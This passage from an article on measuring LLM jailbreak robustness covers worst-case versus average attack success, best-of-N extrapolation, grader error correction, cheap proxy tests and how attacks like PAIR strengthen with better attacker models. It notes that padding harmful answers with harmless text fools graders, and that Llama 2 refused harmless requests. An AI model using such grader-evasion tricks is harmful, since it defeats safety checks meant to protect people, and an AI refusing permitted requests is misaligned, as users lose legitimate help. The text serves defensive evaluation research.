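With five families in the test, the chance is one in six if attackers invent one more, and 80% if they invent twenty. The formula doesn't depend on the defence, so the evaluator can lower the chance only by testing more families. If attackers invent twenty more, the evaluator would need 180 held-out families to lower the chance to 10%.

The formula doesn't estimate how much stronger the new attack will be. The highest success rate might rise from 3% to 4% or to 90%. The chance of a new record is also below 80% when ties are likely, as they are if a defence stops nearly everything. For example, if all five test families score zero, a new family that also scores zero is no stronger than the old ones.

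Both calculations assume that premises 1 to 4 hold, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the developer tuned the defence on one of the five families, that family's failure provides little evidence about new ones. If attackers can study the defence, a future family has an advantage that the old ones lacked, and the order of the families becomes informative. Evaluators also tend to choose published attacks with working code, and these can be closely related. GCG and AutoPrompt, whose results correlated at 0.88 in the study by Che and colleagues, should count as little more than one family.

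### Two defences that change places

With so few families, the way the evaluator combines them can decide which defence looks better. In this invented example, the figures are attack success rates:

| Attack family | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 1% | 12% |
| Rewriting by another model | 1% | 10% |
| Role-play | 2% | 14% |
| Ciphers | 1% | 11% |
| Long conversations | 40% | 13% |
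| Average | 9% | 12% |
| Worst family | 40% | 14% |

Defence A has the lower average and does better against four of the five attack families. But anyone who can hold a long conversation with it will get through 40% of the time, while no family gets through Defence B more than 14% of the time. The average hides this weakness, as it did with the image attacks of Kang and colleagues, so a developer who fears a single serious failure should prefer Defence B.

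The table also shows that a worst-case figure can depend on a single family of attacks. Without the long conversations, Defence A's worst result would be 2% instead of 40%, while Defence B's would still be 14%. An evaluator can check for this by leaving out each family in turn and recalculating. If one family can change the result this much, a family the evaluator didn't think of could too.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should state what it estimates before they compare two rates. They liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Comparing one defence's average with another's worst case would be the same kind of mistake.

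### What a longer search would find

The 14% for Defence B is only a lower bound on its worst case, as is any result from a finite search. The gap between the two depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator makes.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison in which a method that varied a model's output settings appeared to succeed 89% of the time and GCG, another attack, only 31%. The first method could choose the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore measured different things and couldn't show which attack was stronger.

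Repeated attempts can even succeed without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, using settings that made its answers vary a lot, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. But some of the requests that succeeded may have been harmless, because the set of requests was poor. It included a question about how to use adult dating apps, and of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's policy on political activities, only one clearly did.

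Evaluators can't run every attack thousands of times, but they can estimate what would happen if they did. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. They fit a curve (a beta distribution) to the chance of success per attempt across requests, which gives them a number α. If S(n) is the share of requests that an attacker breaks within n attempts, their estimate for a larger number N is

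S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α.

With α = 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that the attack fails to break. An attack that breaks 60% of requests in 100 attempts would break about 80% in 1,000.

In tests with three attacks, two models and two graders, this method used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points. It treated each request's observed success rate as the true rate, so it assumed that a request that had failed 100 times would never succeed.

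Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained suffix generator beat random changes to letters and capitals on the first attempt. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generator. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt per request would have misidentified the main threat.

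The method predicts what more attempts with the same attack would achieve. Feng and colleagues stress that the fitted numbers apply only to one combination of attack, model and grader, and to one set of requests. A sixth attack family would need its own α, so extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 does not lower the 45% bound.

Computing power also limits the search. With its standard settings, GCG runs a model 256,000 times for each harmful request, according to Beyer and colleagues, so researchers are tempted to cut the search short. Small details of the code can also change the measured success rate. When Beyer and colleagues attacked one Llama model with GCG, several reasonable ways of setting up the attack gave success rates between 71% and 85%. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible whitespace token lowered the success rate by 28%. An evaluator who made that mistake would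 credit the defence with stopping attacks that failed because of a bug.

### When the grader is wrong

A failed search can only make a defence look too strong, but a mistaken grader can err in either direction. If it counts harmless answers as successes, the measured rate may even exceed the true worst case and no longer be a lower bound. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

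measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s).

In their example, two models both produce harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. The grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and flags 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. Knowing that a grader is 80% accurate is therefore not enough to compare the two models.

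False alarms become more likely as the number of attempts grows. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Feng and colleagues also used automatic graders to determine success at 1,000 attempts, so their predictions have the same weakness. The small prediction error shows that their method predicts the graders' verdicts well, but those verdicts may be wrong about which answers were harmful.

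*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic graders against 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, and combining several of them didn't fix this because they tended to make the same mistakes. The human labels covered only answers that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that graders easily get right, so the near-chance result applies to hard cases and not to everything a model writes.

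The more useful finding for evaluators is that correcting for answers wrongly flagged as harmful can change how attacks rank. The researchers multiplied each attack's measured success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes many random variations of a prompt and keeps the most harmful-looking answer had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

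Errors in the defender's favour can be larger still. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier built for grading caught 97% of harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. If 40% of a set of answers were harmful and these error rates held, the classifier would put the attack success rate at about 47%, while the language models would put it anywhere from 3% to about 30%. Surrounding a harmful answer with harmless-sounding text changed the language models' verdicts at least 57% of the time, so a defence that only taught a model to apologise before complying could score very well with such a grader.

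An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

s = (measured rate − f) ÷ (t − f).

In the example of the two models, this gives 50% for both. But the error rates have to be measured on the tested model's answers to the attacks in the test. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular graders on almost 5.3 million answers and found that the attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand. Because a grader's error rates can vary between attacks, a grader that worked on the held-out attacks needs a new check when a new family of attacks appears.

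### Predicting an expensive test from a cheap one

Testing more attack families costs money, so a cheap test that could stand in for several expensive ones would help. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of attackers with six methods, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks. Together, the methods produced 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and the group succeeded on a request if any prompt worked. The success rate is therefore close to a worst case over the six methods. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if two graders agreed.

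They ran the group of attacks against 33 open models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and tried to predict its success with three quick tests. Direct prompting sends the plain request once. Prefilling also writes the first few words of a compliant answer for the model. An embedding-space attack adjusts the numerical form of the prompt. Like the tampering attacks of Che and colleagues, it requires access to the model's internals. The full group took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on a powerful chip, while direct prompting and prefilling took about one second and the embedding-space attack about five.

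Direct prompting ranked models from different families best. Its rank correlation with the group's success was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. This is surprising because plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models, apart from those that the group broke almost every time. Small differences, such as between 1% and 3%, still helped rank the models, provided that the researchers used at least 50 requests. With fewer, robust models would often score exactly zero and couldn't be ranked against each other.

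An evaluator can't tell from a low score on plain requests how often the group of attacks will succeed. Among variants of one Llama model, the linear correlation between the two success rates was only 0.62. Embedding-space attacks were better for estimating the group's success rate, and the best linear correlation in the study was 0.87. An evaluator might use plain requests to choose among many versions of a defence, then use the resources saved to try more attack families against the best few. The researchers tested something similar by training a model with representation rerouting for between 1 and 300 steps, and all three less demanding tests tracked the group's success reasonably well as training went on.

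The correlations would probably be lower among models that are all well defended. The 33 models ranged from very weak to fairly robust, and models that differ a lot are easier to rank. Beyer and colleagues expect to need more requests as models improve, and say that other attacks and larger models still need testing. The study shows that known attacks that use few resources can predict the results of known attacks that use many. This is a reason to expect some regularity among attacks, but the study included no multi-turn attacks.

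### The same attack with a better model behind it

Some attacks can grow stronger without a new method. Anyone can improve PAIR, for example, by using a better model to write its prompts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals and used them as attackers, with PAIR and three other methods, including the multi-turn attack Crescendo. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets, 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts per request.

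They measured general ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two models:

logit(success rate) = k × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) + b,

where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The median curve had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For a target that scores 73% on the exam, this predicts a success rate of about 8% for an attacker that scores 50%, 31% for one that also scores 73%, and 72% for one that scores 88%.

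A deployed model's score stays fixed, while attackers can switch to each new open model as it comes out. A developer who tested the target above with the weakest of those attackers would have reported 8%. After two upgrades to the attacker's model, with the same attack and the same defence, the figure would be 72%. Later attackers will tend to have better models, which undermines the assumption that the order of attacks carries no information. A report that a defence was tested against PAIR is also incomplete unless it names the model that wrote the prompts. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

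The same curve implies that attacks should succeed less often as targets improve if the attacker's ability stays fixed, and the researchers forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. A developer's models might then do better against the same human testers each year even if its safety training hadn't improved. The test results would be accurate for unaided human attackers but too optimistic for people who attack with the latest models.

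These forecasts rest on four attacks that all use a language model to write prompts in a human style, so the forecasts may not apply to suffix searches. Stronger methods shifted the curve, and a future method could shift it further. A small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks might also do much better than its exam score suggests. An automatic grader decided which attempts had succeeded, and each pair's score was the best of up to 25 attempts, so failed attempts wrongly marked as successes may have raised some of the rates.

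The exam score is also a crude measure of how well a target resists attacks. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models predicted results for leading closed models well, but four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavier safety training explains this, though it had a drawback in Llama 2, which was known for refusing harmless requests too. Later Llama models followed the general trend.
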